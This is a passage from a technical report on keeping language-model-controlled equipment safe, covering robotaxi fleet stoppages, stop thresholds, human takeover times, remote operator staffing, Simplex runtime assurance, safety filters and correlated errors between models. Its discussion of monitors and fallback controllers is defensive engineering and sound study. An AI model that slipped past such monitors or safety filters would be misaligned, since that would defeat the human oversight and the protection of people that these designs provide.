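Some of the stopped robotaxis were on overpasses and elevated roads, and some passengers were inside for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). The doors could open, but some passengers hesitated to step out into heavy traffic (Reuters, republished by 93.5 The Lloyd). The police reported no injuries, but Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions online videos in which other vehicles had rear-ended stopped robotaxis.

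The police suspected a system failure, and Baidu had still not published the cause in early September, according to the Chinese news site FintecDaily. A July article on another Chinese site, ifeng, offers the unofficial explanation that the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a minimal risk strategy that stopped each car where it was. If that is correct, the cars did what their designers had intended, and the default was at fault. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 also left Waymo cars standing in traffic.

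Stopping can be tolerable for one car but much worse when a hundred stop at once. Suppose ten recovery crews each need 15 minutes to move a car. If 100 cars stop on 100 different evenings, each blocks the road for 15 minutes, for a total of 25 hours. If they all stop on the same evening, the last ones block it for two and a half hours, and the total rises to about 138 hours. Traffic jams would slow the crews further.

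If a fleet depends on a language model in a remote data centre and each car stops in its lane when it gets no answer, an outage at the supplier becomes a common-cause failure of the whole fleet. A car that relies only on its own computer to stop can at least pull over to the roadside. A draft Chinese standard described by ifeng would require robotaxis to cope on their own when the connection fails.

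*La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China suspended its robotaxi authorisations after the stoppage and had restored them by late July. FintecDaily reports that Apollo Go returned to some outer districts of Wuhan in August, after about four months.

### The stopping threshold

Whether to stop depends on how likely the model is to be wrong and on how much harm each choice would do. Let *p* be the chance that the model's output is wrong, *S* the expected harm of stopping, and *W* the expected harm of acting on a wrong output. If acting on a correct output does no harm, carrying on causes an average harm of *p* × *W*, while stopping causes *S*. Stopping is therefore better when

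*p* > *S* / *W*.

The table applies this rule to the three running examples. The figures are invented, and harm means the number of serious injuries or deaths per million occasions.

| Equipment and response | Harm of the response, *S* | Harm of acting on a wrong output, *W* | Respond if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor: close the feed | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Car: stop on the hard shoulder | 100 | 20,000 | 0.5% |
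| Car: stop in the lane | 1,000 | 20,000 | 5% |
| Ventilator: stop pumping | 900,000 | 10,000 | Never |
| Ventilator: ignore the model and keep the last good settings | 20 | 10,000 | 0.2% |

For the ventilator, *S* / *W* is 90, and no probability can exceed 1, so the ventilator should never stop pumping because of a doubtful answer. Ignoring the model does far less harm than stopping the pump, so even a slight suspicion justifies ignoring it. In the car, a 1% chance of error justifies pulling onto an available hard shoulder but not stopping in the lane. The right response can therefore change within seconds, for example when the car drives onto a bridge with no shoulder.

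Other protection also raises the threshold. The reactor figures assume that nothing else would catch a dangerous temperature target. If an independent pressure trip prevents 99% of the resulting injuries, *W* falls from 1,000 to 10 and the threshold rises from 0.1% to 10%. Operators can then accept more mistakes from the model before they shut the plant down.

The rule also holds only if stopping prevents all the harm from the wrong output. If stopping prevents only a share *e*, the threshold becomes *S* / (*e* × *W*). For example, if a late stop on the hard shoulder prevents half the harm, the threshold doubles from 0.5% to 1%. Zheng and colleagues define an "inevitable failure set" as the states from which no control action can prevent a failure. Even in these states, a late response can be worthwhile. In the earlier example of an obstacle 50 metres ahead, a car at 120 km/h cannot stop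 in time, but braking at 8 m/s² would reduce the impact speed to about 63 km/h.

The hardest number to find is *p*. Lin and colleagues' experiments showed that a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to it, so designers have to estimate *p* from how often alarms turn out to be real. For the imaginary monitor in the previous section, about 1% of alarms were real. With the figures above, such an alarm justifies closing the reactor's feed, pulling onto the hard shoulder or keeping the ventilator's last settings, but not stopping in a motorway lane.

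*S* and *W* are also uncertain, particularly for rare accidents. If the designers underestimate the harm of a wrong output by a factor of ten, their threshold is ten times too high. The formula also averages harm without regard to who is hurt. For example, stopping in a lane may protect the car's passengers while endangering people in the vehicles behind it.

### Spurious trips and disabled monitors

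A single unnecessary stop may do little harm, but the harm adds up if stops are frequent. Suppose the motorway car has the same imaginary monitor, with about 36 false alarms an hour and one real error every three hours, and drives on after each stop. With the table's figures, 1,000 hours of driving would lead to the following:

| Response to each alarm | Stops | Serious injuries or deaths |
|---|---|---|
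| No monitor | 0 | 7.2 |
| Stop on the hard shoulder | 36,000 | 3.7 |
| Stop in the lane | 36,000 | 36 |

The monitor halves the harm when there is a hard shoulder, but makes the car five times more dangerous than having no monitor when there isn't. These numbers are invented, and a usable car would have to be safer and stop far less often than every 100 seconds. But the calculation shows that a monitor that catches almost every error can still cause more injuries than it prevents.

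Spurious trips cause other problems in reactors. A shutdown can ruin a batch, and restarting takes the vessel through temperatures and pressures that do not normally occur in steady production. Too much caution can also keep equipment from working at all. Zheng and colleagues mention the "frozen robot problem", in which a robot that guards against every worst case can find no acceptable way to move.

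Operators may turn off a monitor that keeps stopping the system they work with. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of errors while it is on, but stops the system so often that operators bypass it half the time. If errors are equally likely at all times, it catches only 49.5% of them. A less sensitive monitor that catches 70% and stays on would protect them better. The real figure could be lower than 49.5%, because operators are most likely to bypass a monitor in the conditions that trigger it most often, and the model may also make more errors in those conditions.

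In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Uber had built a one-second delay into the car's emergency response because it worried about false alarms and needless extreme manoeuvres. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, so the delay took up most of the remaining time. Uber relied on the driver to intervene, but the driver had been looking at a phone.

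## When can a person take over?

Uber's test car depended on a driver who was looking at a phone. Many designs rely on a person in this way because people can often cope with situations nobody planned for. But a person needs time to take over, because they have to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. How much time they need depends on what they were doing beforehand.

| Person | Notice | Understand | Decide | Act |
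|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver supervising the car | Sees the problem or hears a warning | Already knows roughly what the traffic is doing | Chooses to brake, steer or both | Moves hands and feet to the controls |
| Driver doing something else | Hears a warning | Puts down the phone or magazine and looks at the road for the first time in minutes | Makes the same choice with less information | Finds the wheel and pedals |
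| Remote operator | Accepts a request on a screen, perhaps after other requests | Studies camera images and a map | Picks an answer or a path | Sends it to the car, which carries it out |

Most of the measured times come from driving simulators, and the automation was not a language model.

### Drivers who are supervising

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time was measured from the warning, or from the dangerous event if there was no warning, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies reported 520 average times, one for each group and situation, and the mean of these was 2.72 seconds. When drivers were supposed to watch the road, the mean was 2.14 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds across 62 averages.

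Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because drivers hurry only when they have to. In one experiment, people braked 0.87 seconds after a red stop sign appeared. In the slowest, drivers had a 60-second countdown and took over after about 20 seconds. Drivers were also a second faster the second time they took over in the same experiment, but someone whose car fails for the first time after months of trouble-free driving has had no such practice.

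The car in the earlier motorway example leaves its lane after 1.2 seconds, so the average supervising driver would be too late. Drivers who keep a hand on the wheel might be quicker, but Zhang and colleagues excluded studies that required this. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) gives a mean takeover time of 1.14 seconds, calculated from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. These happened in real cars, probably with trained test drivers. Even with a driver that quick, the car would have only 0.06 seconds to detect the fault, so another controller has to keep the car in its lane while the driver takes over.

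### Drivers who are doing something else

In Zhang and colleagues' data, drivers who did not have to watch the road took a mean of 2.80 seconds to take over, only 0.7 seconds longer than supervising drivers. But that comparison is across experiments with different warnings and traffic. Within the same experiment, holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds on average, and having closed eyes added 1.19 seconds, although few studies tested closed eyes.

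The average takeover time also understates how long the slowest drivers need. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds across drivers. Takeover times have a long upper tail. If these drivers' times followed a lognormal distribution, a common curve of that shape, about four in ten would need longer than the average, one in 20 more than 7.8 seconds, and one in 100 more than 10.3 seconds. A car at 120 km/h travels about 340 metres in 10.3 seconds.

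The rules for automated lane-keeping systems give the driver 10 seconds to take over. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) tested this limit with 97 people in two driving simulators. Each made eight motorway drives while watching a film, playing Tetris, reading, doing a puzzle, drinking, pretending to eat popcorn or doing nothing. The researchers did not mention the 10-second limit and asked people to take over when they felt ready. Some took longer than 10 seconds, and even putting the lid back on a pen could delay them.

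People using phones often took over quickly but kept using them while driving, and few participants checked their mirrors. A short takeover time can therefore mean the driver grabbed the wheel without understanding the traffic. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found a similar difference between first reactions and conscious control. Drivers who knew more about their surroundings looked up and switched modes sooner, but those with less spare mental capacity were slower to take conscious control.

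Liang and colleagues found that drivers take over better when a warning gives them somewhat more time than they need, but worse when it gives them far too much. Drivers may treat a very early warning as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should predict how long the driver will need and add a buffer. To do this, the car would have to assess the driver's state correctly.

### Remote operators

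A remote driver steers the car over a video link, while a remote assistant answers a question or suggests a path and the car does the driving. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes the steps of remote driving, based on interviews with experts. The operator receives a notification, connects to the car and assesses the situation. Once the car is in a safe state, the operator takes over, drives it past the difficulty and hands control back. The car therefore needs its own fallback to reach that safe state.

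In *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, Nick, Käppler and Deml timed 18 people aged 19 to 35 as they helped a simulated car past obstacles. Labelling the obstacle took an average of 28 seconds (standard deviation 7), drawing a path took 34 (SD 14) and setting waypoints took 36 (SD 15). These times exclude any wait for a free operator, because timing started when the participant accepted the request and requests came one at a time.

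The connection adds much less delay. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for connections to its US assistants and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A car at 50 km/h travels 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, which matters a great deal to someone steering it remotely but little to someone who needs half a minute to answer a question.

The connection to a remote operator can also fail. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, includes seven companies' descriptions of their remote assistance. Several of the companies said that their cars seek a minimal risk condition, typically at the roadside, if they cannot reach an operator in time.

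Remote assistants also make mistakes. In January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were on. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The following month, Waymo told a senator's office that its cars can reject an assistant's suggestion, but this car acted on the wrong answer.

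### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistant and waits for an answer before going. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment.

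According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission, some traffic signals had failed by noon, but the cars crossed the dark junctions without notable problems for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo recalled some cars because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests from the cars rose far above normal. Answers slowed down, and some cars waited for them at dark junctions. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking its cars or sending them back to depots.

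Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the 829 cars that drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The regulator counts stops in which a car cannot proceed without outside help, though Waymo says some of these were caused by ordinary traffic or other drivers. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, of which there were at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

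Some robotaxis blocked others. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first. That is difficult if remote assistants deal with each car separately.

The shortage of people affected the emergency services as well as the cars. The stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation, according to SFCTA. City staff called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold (The Voice of San Francisco).

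Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's account supports that view. Sending a request to a person was a sensible precaution when a single car reached a dark signal, but the power cut caused many cars to send requests at once.

Waymo has since added an alert for staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. The company can also mark part of a city as blacked out. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Waymo's Chinmay Jain says that cars receiving this message do not need to contact an assistant at dark signals. One person's decision can now cover hundreds of cars, which shortens the queue, but a wrong decision would also affect all of them.

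These changes are mostly designed for power cuts. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should also demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. An earthquake could damage roads and mobile networks as well as traffic lights, so the cars might need more human help when they have no connection to request it.

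### How many operators a fleet needs

A simple formula gives the average number of operators who are busy:

busy operators = vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × hours per request.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 vehicles, each vehicle sends one help request every two hours, and each request takes an operator one minute. Then about 8 operators are busy on average (1,000 × 0.5 × 1/60). If a citywide fault makes each vehicle send ten requests an hour, the average rises to about 167 operators.

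Even on a normal day, eight operators are not enough, because requests sometimes arrive together. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, vehicles would wait more than a minute on average with nine operators and about three seconds with twelve.

Suppose the company has 20 operators on duty when the citywide fault begins. They can answer 1,200 requests an hour, so each of the 1,000 vehicles gets an answer every 50 minutes on average. But a vehicle drives for only six minutes before it needs help again, so it stands still for the other 44, and about 880 vehicles are stationary at any moment. If each request took 30 seconds, close to the fastest average that Nick and colleagues measured, the company would need 83 operators to keep up.

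In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars. If all 70 were answering requests and each request took one minute, they could handle 4,200 an hour, or 1.4 per car. Rivers put the fleet at 4,488 cars in November, so the same staff could handle fewer than one request per car per hour. Waymo may have hired more assistants since, and some of the 70 have other duties. Outsiders cannot compare this capacity with normal demand because all seven companies refused to tell the senator's office how often their cars request help.

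Paying 167 operators to wait for a rare fault would be expensive. Designers can reduce the number of requests, as Waymo did, or have the vehicle move out of the way before it requests help. They need to do the same for a language model that requests help when it is unsure. KnowNo, the robot planner described earlier, requested help at least once in 92% of its tasks. A bad model update could make every machine in a fleet request help more often on the same day.

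### Over-reliance and lost skills

An operator who watches a reliable system for years gets little practice at running it. In 2014, Casner and colleagues used a Boeing 747-400 simulator to test how well 16 airline pilots had kept their manual flying skills. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. A person who takes over from a faulty model needs these mental skills.

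Doctors may lose skills within months of starting to use AI. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it to highlight possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The AI recognised images and was not a language model. The study was not a randomised trial, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain part of the drop.

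Language models can mislead people who still have their skills. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. This group scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the group with correct advice. The trial was small and used written cases, but the physicians were free to ignore the advice and knew that AI makes mistakes.

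A language model's explanation of why it is handing over control can mislead the operator, because it can mix measurements with guesses and state both with the same confidence. Suppose the model attributes a rising temperature to a stuck cooling valve when the real cause is a failed pump. The operator may spend the first few minutes checking the valve, and could have found the failed pump sooner without the explanation.

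A driver may have no time to discover a mistake in the model's explanation. NVIDIA's Alpamayo once described a car in the next lane as directly ahead. A driver who took over believing this might brake hard for no reason. Designers can reduce this risk by showing the raw readings first and marking which parts of the explanation the model inferred. When the driver has only seconds to react, a plain warning is safer than a paragraph of text.

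### Proving that people can run the plant

Under one proposal for chemical plants, staff would have to show that they can run the plant safely for 72 hours without AI before the plant comes to depend on it. The plant would also set conditions in advance for switching off the AI, such as corrupted sensor data, unstable controls or an operator's suspicion that something is wrong. The operator at the console could switch it off without asking a manager.

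Drills would measure how long staff take to bring the plant under stable manual control, with a target of perhaps 30 minutes. After a real failure, the AI would at first only advise while people continued to run the plant.

In 2022, Yokogawa and JSR reported that an AI system had controlled part of a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days. The system used reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, and was not a language model. Plants with such systems normally keep a separate safety shutdown, so operators who take over from the AI do not have to prevent an explosion by hand. They must keep the plant stable or shut it down in an orderly way.

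The proposal has several practical problems:

- **Risk.** Running a hazardous plant by hand for three days could cause the accident that the drill is meant to prevent. A simulator avoids this, but only tests the staff properly if it behaves like the real plant.
- **Too little practice.** A 72-hour drill contains six 12-hour shifts. If five crews share them once a year, most operators get one shift of manual practice a year.
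- **Unrealistic conditions.** A plant would probably schedule the drill for a quiet week with experienced staff on duty. A real failure could come at night, during a storm or in the middle of a cyberattack.
- **Lost production.** The AI may run the plant closer to its limits than people safely can. If output fell by 10% during one 72-hour drill a year, however, the plant would lose only about 0.08% of its annual production. Extra staff and training would probably cost more.

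The evidence for the proposal is also indirect, since it comes mainly from aviation and medicine. Nobody has shown that a 72-hour test would predict how a plant's staff cope with a real AI failure. Short, frequent and unannounced simulator drills would give each crew more practice, and a longer test could then check whether the shifts can work together without the AI.

Drills help only when people have enough time to act. Reactor operators may have many minutes if the pressure trip is working. But a driver who is reading a magazine can't take the wheel within a second, however much they have practiced, so the car needs a second controller that can take over that quickly.

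## How can a system keep running when the model cannot be trusted?

Engineers paired capable controllers with simpler backups long before language models existed, so much of the theory comes from other kinds of software. The pairing works only if the backup takes over while the equipment can still recover and does not fail for the same reason as the model.

### The Simplex design

The best-known arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment and to update control software while the equipment was running. It has three parts:

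- **A high-performance controller** does the job well, but nobody has shown that it is safe. A language model would go here.
- **A safe controller** is simple enough for engineers to verify. It keeps the equipment out of danger but may do the job slowly or badly.
- **A safety monitor** decides from moment to moment which controller is in charge. Engineers have to design its switching rule afresh for each use.

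Runtime assurance is the general name for designs like this. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, calls the backup a "Guardian Angel" and gives a nuclear plant's emergency diesel generators and reactor protection system as examples. In a ventilator, a language model could adjust pressure and rate, with a fixed breathing pattern as the backup. The monitor would switch to the fixed pattern before airway pressure or the patient's oxygen level became dangerous.

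Clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, describes a backup built with "non-AI" techniques, which can be another controller or a power-off. The system is fail-safe if the backup turns the power off and fail-degraded if the backup is a slower or cruder controller. It would be fail-operational only if the backup performed as well as the job requires, but such a backup would leave little reason to use the model.

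A Simplex monitor checks whether the backup could still control the system safely after the model's next command. Like the reactor's pressure trip, it does not need to determine whether the model is right, so a wrong but harmless setting does not trigger a switch to the backup.

The model can therefore change without the safety argument changing. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls this separation the design's main promise, because suppliers replace learned components far faster than anyone can recertify a whole control system. It also warns that a widely used way of certifying such systems makes the safety argument depend on the model. Separation fails, for example, if engineers set the switching threshold from the errors that one version of the model made in tests, since the next version may make larger ones.

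Customers usually cannot inspect the internals of hosted language models. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that advise industrial operators, points to Black-Box Simplex, a variant that uses runtime checks and needs no access to the controller's internals.

### The last moment to switch

Switching only when the equipment is about to become dangerous is usually too late, as with the earlier car whose monitor detected an obstacle only 50 metres ahead.

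Engineers therefore distinguish the safe set, which contains every state in which no harm has occurred, from the smaller recoverable set, which contains the states from which the backup can still keep the equipment safe. Zheng and colleagues define the closely related control-invariant set. From any state in such a set, at least one command leads to another state in the set, so the equipment can stay inside it indefinitely. For Simplex, the backup itself must give that command, so a state is not recoverable if only a more capable controller could keep the equipment safe.

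Suppose a car is approaching a stationary queue, and its backup needs τ = 0.5 seconds to take over and then brakes at *a* = 6 m/s². At speed *v*, the car is recoverable only if the gap to the queue is at least

*v* × *τ* + *v*² / (2 × *a*).

At 120 km/h this comes to 17 + 93 = 110 metres. At 50 km/h it is 23 metres, so no single distance can serve as the threshold. If the car is travelling at 120 km/h and the monitor waits until the gap is 50 metres, the car hits the queue at about 96 km/h, even though the backup works perfectly.

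The monitor also has to allow for the time between its checks. If it checks ten times a second, the car travels another 3 metres before the next check, so the monitor must switch at about 113 metres or earlier.

These distances depend on assumptions about the road. If rain reduces the available braking to 3 m/s², the car needs 202 metres to stop instead of 110. A monitor set for a dry road would switch to the backup 92 metres too late. Designers can set the monitor for the worst road, but then the backup takes over far more often than it needs to.

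### Safety filters

A safety filter sits between the model and the equipment and changes a command only as much as safety requires. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts this gradual correction with the all-or-nothing switch in Simplex. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) describes a filter that lets harmless commands through unaltered and replaces dangerous ones with safe ones.

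Many filters use a control barrier condition:

*ḣ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −*γ* × *h*(*x*).

Here *x* is the state of the equipment and *u* is the command. The function *h* measures the safety margin, which is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at its edge. The margin's rate of change under the command is *ḣ*, and the positive number *γ* sets how fast the margin may shrink. When the margin is large, the right-hand side is strongly negative and the filter allows almost any command. At the edge, the right-hand side is zero, so the filter allows only commands that keep the margin from shrinking.

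For the car, *x* consists of the gap and the speed, and *u* is the braking. If the brakes act at once, the margin is the gap minus the 93 metres that the car needs to stop. With *γ* set to 0.2 per second, the condition gives these limits at 120 km/h:

| Gap to the queue | Margin | Least braking that the filter accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 207 m | None; the car may accelerate at up to 1.5 m/s² |
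| 200 m | 107 m | 2.1 m/s² |
| 150 m | 57 m | 3.9 m/s² |
| 93 m | 0 m | 6.0 m/s² |

With a gap of 200 metres, the filter does nothing if the model brakes at 3 m/s², but if the model brakes at only 1 m/s², the filter raises the braking to 2.1 m/s². Passengers feel a gentle correction long before the car would need an emergency stop.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers such designs in clause 10.2.3 under the name "safety cage". It warns that simple limits can be so tight that the AI component merely copies the limiter and serves no purpose. Fixed output limits are also usually unsuitable for equipment that responds slowly, since the danger depends on the equipment's state as well as the latest command. The report recommends barrier functions for such equipment, but notes that they tend to be cautious and do not actively steer it back to safer conditions. It therefore suggests using the barrier to trigger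 a conventional controller, which is the Simplex design.

A filter also protects only against the dangers its designers encoded in *h*. If *h* measures only the gap to other vehicles, the filter would let a car pass close to a burning vehicle as long as the lane was clear.

### The aviation standard

Aviation has a published standard for this approach, ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It offers runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, in which engineers show that a function is safe before it is used. ASTM intends the architecture for functions not developed to traditional aerospace standards, including off-the-shelf products. A language model would fit that description, although ASTM did not write the standard with language models in mind.

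The relief applies only to the untrusted function. ASTM requires the parts that provide the assurance to meet the design assurance level set by the aircraft's safety assessment. If a wrong command could crash the aircraft, the monitor and backup need the rigour that the model lacks. The standard also sets requirements for working out the safe boundaries and for how much of the aircraft's behaviour they cover.

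An earlier title of the standard referred only to unmanned aircraft, while the 2021 title covers aircraft systems in general. Nagarajan, Kannan and co-authors, including staff of the US Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing, described the reasoning behind its second revision. Regulators and manufacturers take the idea seriously, but the existence of a standard for the architecture does not mean that a safe boundary exists for a particular language model's job.

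### Why a second copy is a weak backup

Spare copies of the same software share its mistakes, so they protect mainly against hardware faults. *GURU* (2026), which describes an AI system for engineering and operations, cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where faults shared by identical copies are the main concern among common-cause failures. The established defence is to use backups with different designs.

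A small calculation shows how much shared failures matter. Suppose each of two channels fails once in 1,000 demands, and the system fails only if both do. If the failures are independent, this happens with probability

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or once in a million demands.

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both. The probability becomes

0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001, or about once in 10,000 demands.

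The system fails about 100 times as often, and nearly all of its failures come from the shared causes. A third channel barely helps if those causes disable it too. To bring the shared failures alone down to one in a million demands, designers would have to keep them to at most one failure in 1,000.

Two models running in parallel cannot settle a disagreement. If one steers a car left and the other steers it right, comparing their outputs shows that something is wrong but not which model to follow, so the car still needs a separate fallback. Three models can vote, but two that make the same mistake will outvote one that is right.

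### How often different models make the same mistake

Clause 10.2.4 of ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists N-version programming as a method of redundancy, in which developers train several models separately so that they will probably not fail on the same cases. Recent measurements give little reason to assume that separately trained language models will fail on different cases.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison, covering more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A designer who picks the two most accurate models may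 therefore get two that tend to make the same mistakes.

Voting can be less accurate than using the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority often outvoted it. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models in a panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel provided about as much information as two independent judges. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that 17 vision-language models were equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

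Two other studies measured the correlation between models' errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the models always fail together). *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared repeated answers from one model with answers from different models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared frontier models, the most capable ones, with smaller open-weight models as judges of other models' answers. If two channels each fail with probability *p* and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both fail with probability *p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*). The last column applies this formula to channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands.

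| Pair | Error correlation | Source | Both fail about once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, sampled repeatedly | 0.68 | *LLMs as a Jury* | 1,500 demands |
| Different models, same family | 0.52 | *LLMs as a Jury* | 1,900 |
| Different models, different families | 0.47 | *LLMs as a Jury* | 2,100 |
| Frontier models, different providers | 0.42 | *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 2,400 |
| Frontier model and open-weight model | 0.07 | *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 14,000 |

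The last column is only an illustration. The models in these tests erred far more often than once in 1,000 questions, and their rare errors might coincide more or less often than their common ones. None of the tests involved controlling equipment. Still, even the best pair in the table is about 70 times worse than independence would predict.

Mixing different models brings some benefit. *LLMs as a Jury* found that consensus between models helped most when their errors were least related. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which voting among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), each of the twelve models tested gained more from being combined with different models than with more copies of itself.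 But the strongest pair had a reliability of 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 that the better model in that pair reached alone.

Different brand names are poor evidence that models fail independently, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also concludes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists some likely reasons, including overlapping training data and models derived from a common base. Engineers would have to measure how often the models fail together on their own task, and measure again after every update.

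The channels can differ in more than their models. Clause 10.2.4 suggests varying the development teams, training data, labelling rules, hardware, sensors, problem formulations and AI techniques. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) similarly favours functional redundancy, in which different algorithms or sensors do the same job. A language model that interprets camera images and a conventional controller that brakes when a radar detects an obstacle have much less in common than two language models. Both may still fail because of a shared power supply, a damaged road or a badly written requirement. Under the clause, designers may argue that redundant networks have no common-cause failures, but they should support the argument with testing and simulation.

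### AESOP

Simplex usually has one fallback that its designers chose in advance. A drone that must abandon a landing may have several, and the best one can depend on things that a simple controller cannot recognise, such as a fire on the roof below. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, let a language model choose. Their system, AESOP, works as follows:

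1. **Detect something unusual.** A small language model turns a description of the scene into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Software compares it with embeddings from normal flights and raises an alarm if the scene is more unusual than 95% of them.
2. **Keep every option open.** The control software plans a path to each available fallback, such as a field or a car park. After an alarm, the drone flies a stretch that all these paths have in common, which usually means slowing down.
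3. **Choose.** Meanwhile, a larger language model considers the scene and either tells the drone to continue or picks a fallback.
4. **Act.** The drone carries out the choice, which is still possible because it has not yet left the shared stretch.

This solves a timing problem. The drone reached the model's chosen fallback in all 500 simulated scenarios. A planner that ignored the model's delay succeeded in 23%, and one that started planning only after detecting danger succeeded in 15%.

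Sinha and colleagues also proved that the drone stays within its physical limits, always has at least one fallback available, and reaches the chosen one by a fixed deadline. The proof assumes that suitable paths exist at the start, that the drone moves as its equations predict, that it can remain safely in each fallback area, and that the larger model answers in time.

The last assumption is hard to meet. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer. On the drone's hardware, cloud requests with step-by-step reasoning averaged 3.1 seconds with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 18.9 seconds with GPT-4. Designers can plan for a longer delay, but the drone then needs a longer shared stretch, which may not exist in a crowded space.

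The 100% success rate measures only how often the drone reached the fallback the model chose, regardless of whether the choice was good. In a separate test with written scenes, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous situations and 10% of harmless ones. It would have continued in the other 11% of dangerous situations, which the guarantee does not prevent. Newer models may choose better, but the proof does not cover their judgement either. Sinha and colleagues left open how to check the choice and what the drone should do if no answer arrives. They also flew a real drone, which landed on another box when the first was occupied and ignored an unfamiliar but harmless keyboard. There were too few of these demonstration flights to estimate a failure rate.

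### FORTRESS

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a system that does its slow work before an emergency. People first write general fallback strategies, such as landing on an empty flat roof. During normal flight, a vision-language model marks suitable places in the camera image, and another model lists possible hazards nearby, such as high temperatures or people at work. The software stores the results.

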